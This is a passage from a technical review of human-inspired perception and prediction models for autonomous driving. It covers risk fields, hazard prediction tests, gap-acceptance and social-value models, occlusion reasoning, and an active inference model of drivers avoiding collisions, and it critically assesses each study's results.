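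Gaze data can distinguish a cause from something that occurs with it only if drivers look at one and not the other. A braking car and its brake lights are in the same place, so a gaze map cannot show which of them made the driver behind slow down. The experiments on peripheral vision raise a more serious problem. If drivers respond to a hazard without looking at it, a gaze map will mark the cause of their braking as irrelevant.

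### Taking an object away

A designer can rank objects without using gaze by asking whether the driver would have acted differently if a given object had been absent. This is the removal test that exposed the misleading weights in PlanT 2.0, used here to produce the ranking rather than check it.

Pao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Potential Fields as Scene Affordance for Behavior Change-Based Visual Risk Object Identification*, describe the usual procedure for identifying a risky object. A network first learns to predict from video whether something is making the ego vehicle stop. When it predicts a stop, the system deletes one object at a time from the video, fills the gap with background and runs the network again. An object's risk score is how much the prediction changes when that object is deleted, and the object with the highest score counts as the reason for stopping.

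Repainting the video for every object is slow, and earlier systems often picked vehicles that had no effect on the car, such as those in the opposite lane. Pao and colleagues switched to an overhead map of the road. They surrounded vehicles, pedestrians and lane lines with repulsive fields, and added an attractive field that falls towards the car's destination. To remove an object, they only deleted its field, which cut computing time by 88%.

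On simulated scenes from CARLA, their method improved on the video version by 20.3% on a score that combines missed hazards and false alarms. It was only 2.6% better than a version with the same map but no fields, so most of the gain came from the overhead view. On real recordings from nuScenes, the improvement was 5.4%. The system did not drive in these tests, which measured how well it identified the object that caused a stop.

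Removal has an advantage on the street with the ball, because a driver would brake with the ball there but not without it. The ball therefore gets a high score even though it could barely damage the car, and the method does not need to represent the child. But the scores are only as accurate as the network's predictions of the driver's response. If the network has learned to brake for the dashboard light, removing the light will change its prediction, and the method will rank the light as the greatest risk. The procedure also starts only when the network predicts a stop, so it misses anything a driver would steer around without stopping.

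### Adding up the risk

The risk field starts from danger rather than behaviour. In *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020) wanted one principle to explain how people drive in many different situations. They drew on Gibson and Crooks's field of safe travel and a 1976 theory that defines perceived risk as the driver's subjective probability of an event multiplied by its consequence.

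They divide the road into a grid. Each square has a cost, which is how bad it would be for the car to be there. It also has a value *z*, which represents the driver's belief that the car could end up there within the next few seconds. On a straight road,

*z* = *p*(*s* − *vt*)² × exp(−*y*²/2σ²)

Here *s* is the distance ahead, *y* the distance to the side of the car's path, *v* the speed and *t* how far ahead in time the driver looks. The constant *p* sets the field's height, and σ sets its width. The field is highest at the car and falls to zero at distance *vt*. It widens when the driver turns the wheel, since people steer less precisely at larger angles. Perceived risk is *z* times cost, summed over all squares.

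Kolekar and colleagues fitted the constants to a driver's behaviour and obtained *p* = 0.0064 and *t* = 3.5 seconds, with σ about half a metre. They set the cost of the driver's own lane to 0 and the cost of the area outside it to 500, and obtained a cost of 2,500 for other cars by fitting. At 50 km/h, the field reaches 48.6 metres ahead.

Suppose two squares are both 20 metres ahead. One contains the corner of a parked car, 1.2 metres to the right of the moving car's path. The other is just outside the lane, 1.5 metres to the left. For the parked car, *z* is 0.0064 × (20 − 48.6)² × 0.070 = 0.37, and multiplying by 2,500 gives a risk of 914.

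| Square | At 50 km/h | 30 cm further left | At 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car (cost 2,500) | 914 | 204 | 94 |
| Outside the lane (cost 500) | 41 | 183 | 4 |
| Total | 955 | 387 | 98 |

Moving over reduces the total by more than half, even though it brings the car closer to the edge of the lane. Slowing down reduces it more, because it shortens the field. At 50 km/h the field directly in front of the car has a height of 15, so the values of *z* are not true probabilities. The total also depends on the size of the squares, so it is meaningful only when compared with a threshold on the same grid.

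In the model, that threshold determines when the driver reacts. Below it, the driver accelerates towards a preferred speed and does not try to centre the car in its lane. Above it, the driver first steers to reduce the risk, and brakes only if steering is not enough. The fitted threshold was 3,000 for normal driving and 5,200 for "sporty" driving. Real drivers also seem to tolerate small deviations and correct larger ones.

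The model reproduced trends from earlier studies in seven situations, including curves, narrow lanes, parked cars and overtaking. With only a few constants, it slowed down for tight bends and moved away from parked cars without a special rule for either. However, it was fitted to data from one 25-year-old man in a simulator, and the comparison with other studies checked the direction of each effect more than its size.

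Some of the model's failures follow from how it represents risk. After overtaking, it did not fully return to its own lane, because an empty oncoming lane added little risk. It would speed up at a junction, because there is more open road. It does not respond to red lights, and its risk field extends only forwards, so a van close behind does not increase the risk it calculates.

The model also fails in the ball example. Hitting a ball has a low cost, and there is no object in the gap between the parked cars to which the model could assign a cost. Kolekar and colleagues suggest adding "tactical" costs to places such as junctions. A designer could do the same for gaps between parked cars, but would have to choose those costs, much as AIBA's designers chose its significances.

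### A grid with an enlarged foreground

Engineers can also copy the eye's uneven resolution. In *Occupancy Grid Mapping with Cognitive Plausibility for Autonomous Driving Applications*, Plebe, Kooij and colleagues (2021) trained a network to turn a single camera image into an occupancy grid, an overhead map that marks each square as free or occupied by a vehicle. They made two changes inspired by the brain.

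The first imitates the visual cortex, which devotes much more space to the centre of the view than to its edges. The grid stretches nearby distances and squeezes remote ones with the function

*w*(*Z*) = ln(*Z* + ω) − ln(ω)

*Z* is the distance ahead, and a smaller ω gives a stronger warp. With ω = 2, the stretch from 5 to 10 metres ahead takes up as much of the grid as the stretch from 30 to 53 metres. The second change imitates attention. A standard detector finds the vehicles in the camera image, and the system blanks out everything else before passing the image to the network.

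The overlap between predicted and real vehicles rose from 16.4% to 34.0%. Blanking alone raised it to 20.3% and warping alone to 31.3%. Plebe and colleagues warn that this score may favour the warped grid, so they also measured the distance between the predicted and actual centres of the vehicles. The average error fell from 1.74 to 0.99 metres. It fell from 1.41 to 0.98 metres for vehicles within 15 metres, but rose from 2.11 to 3.96 metres for those more than 30 metres away.

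That trade may be reasonable for a car in slow traffic, but it differs from how people look at the road. *Gaze Strategies in Driving* reports that drivers mostly look at the road about two seconds ahead, which is 28 metres at 50 km/h and 56 metres at 100 km/h. Their sharpest vision is therefore usually directed well beyond the area just in front of the bumper, where the grid has the most detail.

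The blanking is riskier because it removes everything except vehicles, so the ball and the child would both disappear from the image. It also doesn't avoid processing the whole scene, because the detector has to do that first.

### Cameras without a fovea

People have to move their eyes because they see fine detail only in the narrow centre of their vision. A car with cameras on every side can examine the whole scene at once, so training it to copy human gaze may give it a limit it would otherwise lack. It may also learn drivers' mistakes, such as looking at a motorcycle without noticing it. Stapel and colleagues add that where drivers usually look is a reasonable guide to where they should look in normal conditions, but may fail when something unexpected happens.

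Defenders of using gaze can reply that machines have limits too, since a car's computer has to process many images a second. One frame of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels contains about 2.1 million pixels. Shrinking the frame to a quarter of its width and height, and adding two sharp patches of 240 × 240 pixels, reduces the total to about 245,000, or 12% of the original.

Xia, Kim and colleagues (2020) tried a design of this kind in *Periphery-Fovea Multi-Resolution Driving Model Guided by Human Attention*. Their network received a coarse version of the whole view and sharp patches from where it predicted a driver would look. It predicted the car's speed better than a coarse-only network that used the same amount of computing, and the advantage was greatest in critical situations with pedestrians. The test was open-loop, so it doesn't establish that the car would have avoided the pedestrians. Pao and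 colleagues saved computing without imitating people, by using a view from above.

Training data are also scarce. When recordings are few, data on where the driver looked rule out many wrong explanations at once, such as that dashboard lights cause braking. With enough recordings, a network could learn to reject these explanations without gaze data. The argument for using gaze therefore weakens as datasets grow, especially since ordinary driving recordings contain no eye tracking.

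The effect of a gaze map also depends on when the machine uses it. A map used only in training needs no computing on the road, and the network can still learn from the recorded actions to respond to things the map missed. If a map deletes parts of the image while the car is driving, later stages of the system cannot recover what was removed, such as the child who runs out from the gap between the parked cars.

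## Predicting other road users: intentions, negotiation and hidden hazards

Looking at the gap between two parked cars helps a driver only if the driver expects that somebody might come out of it. Predicting what other road users will do, the third of Endsley's levels, is harder than predicting where a ball will roll, because drivers, cyclists and pedestrians have their own plans and respond to one another. Psychologists have measured how well people make these predictions, and engineers have built software based on theories of how people make them.

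### What happens next?

In a hazard prediction test, people watch videos filmed on the road that cut to black just as a hazard starts to develop, then say what happens next. *Assessing hazard prediction and risk calibration skills* describes a clip from a test for e-scooter riders. A van passes close to the rider and signals a move into the rider's lane, and viewers then choose from four possible continuations. Anyone who missed the indicator would struggle to predict that the van would cut in.

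The older hazard perception test, part of the British driving theory test, measures how quickly people respond to a hazard while the video keeps running. According to *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, many studies have found that young novices spot hazards about as early as experienced drivers but then take longer to respond. Experience therefore seems to help drivers recognise what a hazard means more than it helps them see it.

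Reaction times do not always distinguish experienced from inexperienced drivers. Wu, Sun and Gu (2021), in *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*, suggest that drivers in developing countries meet so many hazards that experience may make no difference to how quickly they react. They therefore built a prediction test for China.

*Exploring hazard anticipation and stress while driving* (Kerautret, Dabic and Navarro, 2023) describes hazard perception as the only driving skill that researchers have consistently linked to crashes. *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests* (Raftery and Wundersitz, 2026) reports that people who do well on the tests tend to drive more safely. By one estimate, adding a hazard perception test to British licensing cut new drivers' crashes on public roads, excluding low-speed ones, by 11.3% in the following year.

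Correlations like these could arise because careful people both score well and drive safely. A randomised trial is better evidence that the skill itself matters. *How useful is hazard perception as part of driver training*, from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, describes a large American trial of hazard training. The training reduced young men's crash risk in their first year of driving alone but had no significant effect on young women's, perhaps because young women crash less to begin with.

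Anticipating a hazard gives drivers more time to respond. Kerautret and colleagues had 36 people drive in a simulator, where an oncoming car sometimes appeared in their lane. When an alert warned them, they slowed down before the car appeared, and their heart rates peaked lower. The drivers did not have to predict the hazard themselves, so the experiment measured the benefit of advance warning rather than their skill at prediction.

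### Pedestrians, cyclists and drivers take the same test

Castro, Muela and colleagues (2020), in *Hazard Perception and Prediction test for walking, riding a bike and driving*, gave the same test to 79 people in Granada: 30 pedestrians without a driving licence, 14 cyclists, 13 novice drivers and 22 experienced drivers. The test used 60 clips, with equal numbers filmed on foot, from a bicycle and from a car. After each clip, participants said whether they had seen the hazard. If they had, they chose one of three accounts of what happened next and rated the danger.

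On average, participants reported seeing the hazard in 7.5 of every 10 driving clips, 7.1 cycling clips and 6.4 walking clips. In the driving clips, experienced drivers averaged 8.4, cyclists 8.2 and pedestrians 6.7. The cyclists also held driving licences, so their score may reflect driving experience.

When asked what happened next, novice drivers averaged 2.64 correct answers, experienced drivers 2.51, cyclists 2.46 and pedestrians 2.06. Only the difference between novice drivers and pedestrians was statistically significant, so the test did not show that experienced drivers predict better than novices.

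If these scores are out of ten, as the design implies, guessing would have produced similar ones. In the first half of the test, participants reported seeing about 6.1 hazards in every ten clips. Picking one of three answers at random for those clips would give 2.0 correct, which is what they averaged. In the second half, after Castro and colleagues began giving feedback and showing how each clip ended, participants averaged 2.8. But participants also reported more hazards, about 8.1, so guessing would have given 2.7. Castro and colleagues acknowledge that practice alone could explain the improvement.

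### Will the other driver take the gap?

These tests measure how well people predict, but not how they do it. The Commotions model, developed by Gustav Markkula and colleagues, simulates the thinking of two road users whose paths cross. Suppose the ego vehicle has priority and is 45 metres from a junction, travelling at 50 km/h. A driver on the side road can either cross in the 3.2 seconds before it arrives or wait for it to pass. Researchers call this decision gap acceptance.

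The model simulates the side-road driver in repeated steps:

1. The simulated driver receives a noisy reading of the ego vehicle's position and combines it with earlier readings to get a better estimate.
2. The model lists possible changes of speed and combines them with the two possible outcomes, crossing first or crossing second. For each combination it generates paths on which the cars do not collide.
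3. It gives each pair of paths a value for the side-road driver, with deductions for hard acceleration or braking, for delay and for breaking traffic rules. It also estimates the value for the driver of the ego vehicle.
4. It gives more weight to the outcomes that the other driver would also prefer, because that driver is more likely to go along with them. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning about other minds theory of mind.
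5. It adds the new values to those from earlier steps. The simulated driver changes speed only when another action has become clearly better, so small fluctuations do not make the car jerk back and forth.

The noise makes each simulation slightly different. If the side-road driver crosses first in 30 out of 100 simulations, the model predicts a 30% chance that a real driver would take the gap.

Markkula and colleagues designed the model to explain behaviour. In *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic*, Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) tested whether it could also predict behaviour. They made the program about 10,000 times faster and converted real, curved paths into distances along two straight roads, the only layout the model can handle.

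They compared it with two models that learn from recordings. Logistic regression is a simple statistical formula that turns positions and speeds into a probability. Trajectron++ is a neural network that predicts whole paths. The three datasets covered simulated left turns in front of oncoming traffic, drone-filmed entries to German roundabouts, and simulated crossings at a right-angled junction.

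Schumann and colleagues used three measures. The first was how reliably a model gave accepted gaps a higher probability than rejected ones, measured at two moments. The second was the average distance between the predicted and actual paths. The third, measured at the last moment when the ego vehicle could still use the prediction, was the share of rejected gaps that a model could identify while also identifying every accepted gap.

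They ran ten tests on randomly chosen cases and one on the most unusual decisions, in which drivers accepted very small gaps or rejected very large ones. The table shows in how many of the 11 combinations of dataset and measure Commotions did significantly better or worse than each rival.

| Cases | Against logistic regression | Against Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen | 3 better, 2 worse | 4 better, 2 worse |
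| Most unusual | 8 better, 0 worse | 0 better, 2 worse |

The unusual cases matter most, because a theory of human behaviour should help when past recordings are a poor guide. In those cases, Commotions clearly outperformed the simple formula but never the neural network.

Commotions achieved its best results against Trajectron++ when predicting paths. At the roundabouts, its average error was 1.08 metres, compared with 1.43 for Trajectron++ and 1.33 for logistic regression. Commotions itself predicted only whether and when a driver would take the gap. To turn that into a path, Schumann and colleagues used two copies of Trajectron++, one trained on accepted gaps and the other on rejected ones. Logistic regression used the same copies and also had a lower error than the ordinary Trajectron++, so some of the improvement probably came from training separate networks for the two decisions rather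 than from cognitive theory.

The comparison put both models at a disadvantage. Trajectron++ can use longer histories and more road users, but Schumann and colleagues restricted it to what Commotions can process, the current positions and speeds of two cars. They also straightened the roads for Commotions, which removed information. Logistic regression did better with the original two-dimensional paths than with the straightened ones in three of eight comparisons on the left turns and roundabouts.

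Simulating both drivers' reasoning was of little use. Schumann and colleagues also tried versions that simulated only the other driver while the ego vehicle kept its speed. On the unusual cases, these did significantly better than the versions simulating both drivers in 22% of comparisons and worse in 7%, and they needed about half the computing.

### The cyclist who disappears

To predict what a road user will do, a system has to keep track of that road user even when it is hidden. *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2020) gives the example of a car that turns right ahead of the ego vehicle and hides a cyclist. The detector no longer finds the cyclist, but a human driver knows the cyclist is still there.

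Their system copies this by abduction, inferring the best explanation for a set of observations. It keeps a track of each object, which is a record of where the object has been. For every video frame, it predicts where each tracked object should appear and compares these predictions with the detector's output. If a track doesn't match any detection, the object may have left the view or gone behind something, or the detector may have missed it. The programmers write rules for when each explanation is possible, and a logic solver searches for the combination of explanations that fits best.

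In one video, a car passes behind a bus. At frame 235, the system predicts a box 181 pixels wide for the car, but the detector finds no car there. The nearest detection is the bus, whose box covers 96 of those 181 pixels. The system can't match the car's track to the bus, which is a different type of object. Since the two boxes overlap and both vehicles were visible before, it infers that the car is behind the bus and pauses the track. When a car emerges at frame 268, the system resumes the old track instead of treating the car as new.

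The system can also predict where a hidden object will reappear. In another video, a turning car hides a second car at frame 179. The system uses the second car's earlier movement to predict that it will reappear at frame 202, about 107 pixels further to the right. Suchan and colleagues suggest that the ego vehicle could slow down if the predicted position is in front of it.

Tracking was compared with and without this reasoning to measure the benefit. The accuracy score falls with every missed object, false detection and identity switch. An identity switch occurs when the system confuses one object with another or gives a new identity to an object it has already tracked.

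| Recordings | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Identity switches without | Identity switches with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, cars | 45.7% | 50.5% | 1,097 | 165 |
| KITTI, pedestrians | 28.7% | 32.6% | 539 | 115 |
| MOT 2017 | 41.4% | 46.2% | 779 | 800 |
| MOT 2020 | 49.5% | 50.7% | 36,560 | 17,658 |

On KITTI, a set of recordings made from a car, identity switches fell sharply, but false detections increased, from 785 to 1,311 for cars. The baseline was also weak, because it matched objects only by how much their boxes overlapped. A better tracker might leave fewer errors for the reasoning to correct.

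The reasoning ran at about 34 frames per second on KITTI, fast enough for driving, but slowed sharply in crowded scenes. With 100 tracked objects, each frame took about four seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 56 metres. Suchan and colleagues did not test whether the warnings made a car drive more safely.

This method works only if the system saw the object before it was hidden. If a child has been behind a parked car all along, the system has no track to pause and no disappearance to explain.

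Similar logic can represent what a human driver knows. Suchan and Osterloh (2023), in *Assessing Drivers' Situation Awareness in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, apply it to cars that sometimes ask the driver to take over. Drivers need at least 7 to 10 seconds to do this safely. An eye tracker records which vehicles the driver has looked at, and the system infers what the driver believes about the scene. It then compares those beliefs with the sensor data and directs the driver's attention to the most important difference. Relying on gaze is a weakness because drivers can look straight at a motorcycle and still fail to report it.

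### Putting a number on courtesy

Two drivers who want the same piece of road have to negotiate, usually without words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, point out that drivers follow social norms as well as the law. For example, a car that always waits a full three seconds at a stop sign may confuse people who expect it to go.

Drivers differ in how much they give way. Psychologists measure this kind of difference with social value orientation, which expresses how a person weighs their own rewards against someone else's as an angle φ. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used it to predict how drivers behave:

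*U* = *r*(self) × cos φ + *r*(other) × sin φ

The driver tries to maximise *U*, and the two *r* terms are the driver's and the other person's rewards, which depend on factors such as delay, comfort and safe distances. An egoistic driver has an angle of 0° and ignores the other person's reward. A prosocial driver, at 45°, weights both rewards equally. An altruistic driver, at 90°, considers only the other person's reward, and a competitive driver, at −45°, tries to do better than the other person.

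Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. If the oncoming driver slows down to let it turn, that driver loses 2 points and the ego vehicle gains 5. If the oncoming driver carries on, both get 0. An egoistic driver values slowing down at −2, and so carries on. A prosocial driver values it at (−2 + 5) × 0.71 = 2.1, and so slows down. With these invented rewards, the decision changes at about 22°.

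The ego vehicle has to estimate the angle from how the other car moves. Schwarting and colleagues' system predicts a path for each of several possible angles and favours the angle whose path is closest to the one the car actually takes. It plans for all the cars together by searching for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own. The system learns the rewards from recordings of human drivers.

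Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. The baseline treated other cars as moving obstacles that stay in their lanes.

| Prediction method | Error relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.000 |
| Game with egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Game with a continually updated angle | 0.753 |

Part of the headline 25% improvement comes from modelling the merge as a game. Compared with the same game among egoistic drivers, adding social value orientation reduced the error by about 20%, which is still a substantial gain from a single number per driver.

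It is less clear that the angle measures a personality trait. In one merge, the second car appeared egoistic after two seconds, more prosocial after five as it dropped back, and egoistic again once the first car had moved in. A person's character does not change that quickly. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) reports that preferences vary with the task, such as turning left or going straight, and that drivers may act competitively to coordinate with others. The angle may therefore work best as a summary of what a driver is currently doing.

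In a simulated merge, the estimate of how willing the other driver was to give way was inaccurate until the two cars began to affect each other, then quickly approached the true value. The ego vehicle may therefore not learn that a driver is willing to give way until that driver is already doing so, which would limit how far ahead the estimate can help. Schwarting and colleagues tested the left turn only in simulation, where the ego vehicle waited for two egoistic drivers to pass and turned in front of an altruistic one.

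In *SocialTraj*, Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025) combined the idea with a diffusion model, a network that generates possible paths by gradually removing random noise. On recordings from American highways, the closest of its predicted paths was off by an average of 0.28 metres, compared with 0.35 for the best rival. On German motorways, the figures were 0.24 and 0.31. They report that removing the changing angle made predictions worse, but the diffusion model also contributes to the lead over rivals.

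Their main example raises doubts about what the angle means. One car kept moving at about 7 metres per second while another merged in front of it, and the first car's estimated angle rose to about 135°. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as strong altruism. But in the formula, any angle between 90° and 180° gives the driver's own reward a negative weight, so this driver would prefer to be worse off. The car may have been in slow traffic. The estimate could still improve predictions, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a driver is generous.

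### What a pedestrian intends

*Human Cognition Models to Inspire AVs in Interaction Scenes*, from North Carolina State University's Intelligent Cognitive Ergonomics Lab, proposes that machines copy how drivers interpret pedestrians. It applies event models to crossing the road. The current event is the pedestrian's intention, such as waiting to cross. Drivers revise their reading of that intention when it stops predicting the pedestrian's small actions, such as a step or a glance.

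The relevant intention is whether the pedestrian means to cross before the ego vehicle arrives. In the lab's example, a child stands between two lanes of a busy road. The viewer is unsure at first, then decides after about five seconds that the child will not cross in front of the ego vehicle. At seven seconds the child is moving back and forth, and the viewer changes the judgement to "cross". Less than two seconds later, the child runs to the other side, away from the ego vehicle's path.

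The lab collected such judgments from 75 people aged 19 to 77, who each spent about 15 hours annotating videos from a set of 210. They noted when their estimate changed, why it changed and what they would do as the driver. These data could help train a network to recognise intentions, but they record what people say while watching and pausing a video. Drivers have less time and may use cues they can't put into words.

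So far, the lab has presented a theory and a dataset of human judgments, but no driving test or comparison with a predictor that has no concept of intention. The proposal addresses a real weakness in existing predictors, which become less accurate two to six seconds ahead and when pedestrians suddenly change what they are doing. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 to 83 metres in two to six seconds.

### When a theory of people helps

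Engineers who build a theory of human behaviour into a prediction model often hope that it will cope with rare cases. The evidence from Commotions supports a modest version of this hope, since the theory-based model was more robust than a simple formula but not more robust than a good neural network. Even the unusual cases were gap decisions of the kind the model describes. The model has to list every possible outcome, which is feasible when a driver can only go first or second. At a junction with many road users and no obvious list of options, a neural network trained on plenty of recordings has the advantage.

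A theory should also help when data are scarce, because it leaves less to learn. A system can estimate one angle from a few seconds of movement, whereas it could not train a new network for every driver. But Schwarting and colleagues also needed recordings to learn the rewards, and neither they nor Schumann and colleagues compared their models with a network as training data shrank. The Irvine graph system performed well with few training clips, but it used links between objects rather than a theory of how people think.

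Building in an assumption is safest when it is almost always true. A cyclist who goes behind a van still exists, so building this in as a fixed rule carries little risk. Assumptions about courtesy are less reliable because courtesy varies between drivers and countries, and a car that turns across traffic because it has wrongly classified an oncoming driver as altruistic could cause a crash. It is safer to use such an estimate to choose between manoeuvres that would still be safe if the other driver did not give way.

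## Surprise and evasive action: an active inference model of the human driver

Drivers rely on other people to stay in their lanes and give way when they should. When somebody doesn't, a driver may have only a second or two to notice, choose between braking and swerving, and act. Julian Schumann, who led the test of the Commotions model, has since worked with colleagues at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) and the robotaxi company Waymo on a computer model of those seconds, described in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026). Waymo calls the model ReD, short for Reference Driver. It copies human mechanisms so that Waymo can use it as a benchmark for how well its own software avoids crashes, and it isn't intended to drive a car.

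The model applies active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents perceive and act to keep observing what they expect and prefer. A fish expects to be in water and acts to stay there. A driver expects to stay on the road, make progress and hit nothing. The theory represents both expectation and preference with a single probability, *p*(*o*), which is high for observations *o* that suit the agent and very low for those that don't.

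"Surprise" has a technical meaning here. A driver who has seen a crash coming for three seconds is still highly surprised in this sense, because crashes have a very low *p*(*o*).

### One cycle, five times a second

The simulated driver goes through the same steps every 0.2 seconds, starting with perception. People can't read another car's speed directly, but they can see its image grow as they approach. The rate of growth, called looming, depends on the car's width *w*, its distance *d* and the closing speed Δ*v*. An earlier version of the work, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*, includes the formula:

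looming = *w* Δ*v* / (*d*² + *w*²/4)

The simulated driver can't detect looming below 0.00215 radians per second, a threshold from earlier experiments. For a car 1.72 metres wide, the closing speed must reach 0.5 metres per second at a distance of 20 metres, and 4.5 metres per second at 60 metres, before the driver can detect it. If both cars are travelling at the same speed and the one ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the closing speed reaches these values in less than a tenth of a second and three-quarters of a second, respectively.

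The simulated driver then predicts what the other car will do. It holds 75 samples, each a guess about what that car is doing now, and extends each one up to six seconds ahead with random variations in steering and speed. With these variations alone, the model would predict that many harmless oncoming cars will enter the driver's lane. It therefore favours futures in which the other driver follows the rules, and drops this bias once the other car has broken one. In a test of the earlier version, two cars passed each other in their own lanes 20 times. The simulated driver held its course in all but one run with the bias, but braked, moved to the right or did both when the bias was removed.

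The simulated driver then checks its current plan against the predicted futures and adds up the surprise:

*E*(*t*) = *E*(*t* − 1) + λε(*t*)

Here ε is the difference between the best possible score and the score the driver expects from the current plan. The constant λ is about 0.0000011. While the total *E* is below 1, the driver keeps the plan and adds one step to its end. When *E* reaches 1, the driver makes a completely new plan.

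Suppose every sampled future contains a crash three seconds ahead, at a relative speed of 10 metres per second. The model subtracts 10,000 points for each time step after such a crash, and 15 of the plan's 30 steps come after it. So ε is 150,000, each cycle adds 0.17, and the total passes 1 after six cycles, or 1.2 seconds. Uncertainty delays the response. If only half the futures contain the crash, the driver needs twelve cycles, or 2.4 seconds. Both figures ignore the crash getting closer in the meantime.

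Psychologists call this kind of process evidence accumulation, and the Commotions model also uses it. In *Knowing When to Move*, Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 publications on such models of traffic behaviour. Several comparisons suggested that accumulation describes the timing of responses better than a fixed delay or a simple threshold, but accumulation models did not consistently outperform other kinds of model.

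To find a new plan, the simulated driver generates 100 random sequences of steering and acceleration, keeps the best ten, generates 100 more that resemble them, and repeats this for ten rounds. The model caps the number of plans to represent people's limited capacity to think under time pressure. It also allows 0.2 seconds for the driver's foot to move between the pedals.

### Scoring a plan

The driver picks the plan π with the lowest expected free energy *G*:

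*G*(π) = −Σ (pragmatic value + epistemic value)

The sum runs over the 30 time steps. Pragmatic value is the average of ln *p*(*o*) over the sampled futures and measures how well the plan satisfies the driver's preferences. In practice it works like a list of penalties, which the table gives per time step. The penalties for slow driving and hard braking follow from the model's bell-shaped preferences for a desired speed and zero acceleration.

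| Observation | Penalty per step |
|---|---|
| Driving 5 m/s below the desired speed | 50 |
| Driving on a lane line or in an oncoming lane | 1,000 |
| Braking at 6 m/s² | 1,800 |
| Having crashed at a relative speed of 10 m/s | 10,000 |
| Leaving the road | 15,000 |

These penalties make the simulated driver brake at low speeds, where stopping takes little time, and tend to swerve at high speeds, where hard braking would have to last longer.

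Epistemic value measures how much the driver expects to learn:

epistemic value = *H*(*o*) − average of *H*(*o* | *s*)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the driver's uncertainty about what they will observe. The second is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain even if they knew the true state of the world *s*, because their view can be unreliable. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 50% chance that a child is behind a parked van. Moving over for a clear view has an epistemic value of ln 2 − 0 = 0.69. If fog makes the view misleading one time in five, the value falls to 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. Staying where the van blocks the view has no epistemic value, because the driver will see the same thing whether or not the child is there.

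### When the car ahead brakes

In one simulation, two cars travel at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a gap of 1.5 seconds between them. Schumann and colleagues trace what happens:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.8 s | The car ahead starts to brake |
| 1.4 s | The simulated driver notices, and surprise starts to build up quickly |
| 2.0 s | The total reaches the threshold, and the driver plans an emergency stop |
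| 2.2 s | The driver's foot has changed pedals, and the car starts to slow |

The response takes 1.4 seconds, during which the car travels 21 metres. Only the last 0.2 seconds is a fixed delay. In a more urgent case, at 25 metres per second with a one-second gap, the simulated driver notices the braking after 0.2 seconds and has a new plan 0.4 seconds later. It brakes slightly and steers round the braking car. But its search missed the best option, so it stays between two lanes and needs two more plans to correct this.

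The researchers ran 896 simulations, 32 for each of 28 combinations of speed and gap. They compared the response times with a line that summarises earlier experiments on people. Like real drivers, the simulated driver responded later when the gap was longer and braked harder when the situation was more urgent. For gaps of 1.5 seconds or less, its response time levelled off at about one second, and it crashed only at the shortest gap, half a second. The human data do not include gaps that short. There are also no detailed data on when people brake and when they swerve, so the model's choices between the two remain predictions.

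### An oncoming car

The second test used a simulator experiment at the University of Leeds, which allowed a closer comparison. An oncoming car suddenly steered towards the participant's lane in one of three ways. When it cut across at a steep angle, most participants avoided it by steering towards the lane it had left. When it came only partway into their lane, they typically passed it on the shoulder side. In the medium condition, it headed straight at them and most crashed.

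The model reproduced all three patterns in 64 runs per condition, compared with 21 to 22 people. In one medium run, the simulated driver first braked and steered slightly towards the shoulder because it expected the other car to return to its lane. It made four new plans in 1.4 seconds, but none removed the danger, and it crashed 0.4 seconds after the last one.

The typical response times also matched, at roughly 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after the other car began to turn. But people steered earlier when the incursion was shallower, and the model did not reproduce this. In the shallow condition, it typically steered at least half a second later than people did. Schumann and colleagues suggest that people differ in how much they prefer braking to swerving.

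They also ran this test on ADAPT, a neural network that learns to predict movements from recordings. ADAPT did not capture human behaviour well, which they attribute partly to the shortage of emergencies in the training data.

### A junction the model was not fitted to

The researchers had adjusted thirteen settings by hand to match people in the first two scenarios. They kept the same settings for a third, based on a Canadian simulator experiment in which a car turned right on a red light into the path of a driver who had a green light. The turning car waited at the line before pulling out in one version and never stopped in the other.

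The human data were the first responses of 26 people per version, and the researchers ran the model 96 times on each version. Both the people and the model usually avoided a crash when the car had waited, and often crashed when it had not. Their median response times generally differed by no more than 0.2 seconds. In the second version, the model crashed slightly less often than people did, perhaps because about a tenth of the people crashed without noticeably reacting and may have been distracted. The model's response times also varied less than people's, as one might expect when a single set of settings represents everyone.

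This is the strongest evidence for the model, because most of the models that Bontje and colleagues reviewed were never tested on data other than those used to fit them. But the test still required some new input, because the researchers program the relevant rules, such as keeping to a lane or giving way, separately for each scenario. The give-way rule had a large effect at the junction. Without the expectation that others follow the rules, the simulated driver reacted sooner and avoided nearly every crash.

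### Which human limits cause the crashes

The researchers removed the model's mechanisms one at a time. They also raised the number of plans it considered per search from about 1,000 to about 10,000. Several of these changes made the model drive more safely in some conditions but less like a human.

| Change | Effect on crashes | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many plans | Fell from 82.3% to 51.6% in the medium oncoming-car condition | More computing |
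| No random variation in predictions | None in the oncoming-car or junction tests | Could swerve into a car that turns back |
| No expectation that others follow rules | Fewer in the medium condition, almost none at the junction | More in the shallow condition, and overcautious in ordinary traffic |
| No accumulation of surprise | None at the junction when the other car did not stop | Crashed in most shallow runs, after stopping in the other car's path |

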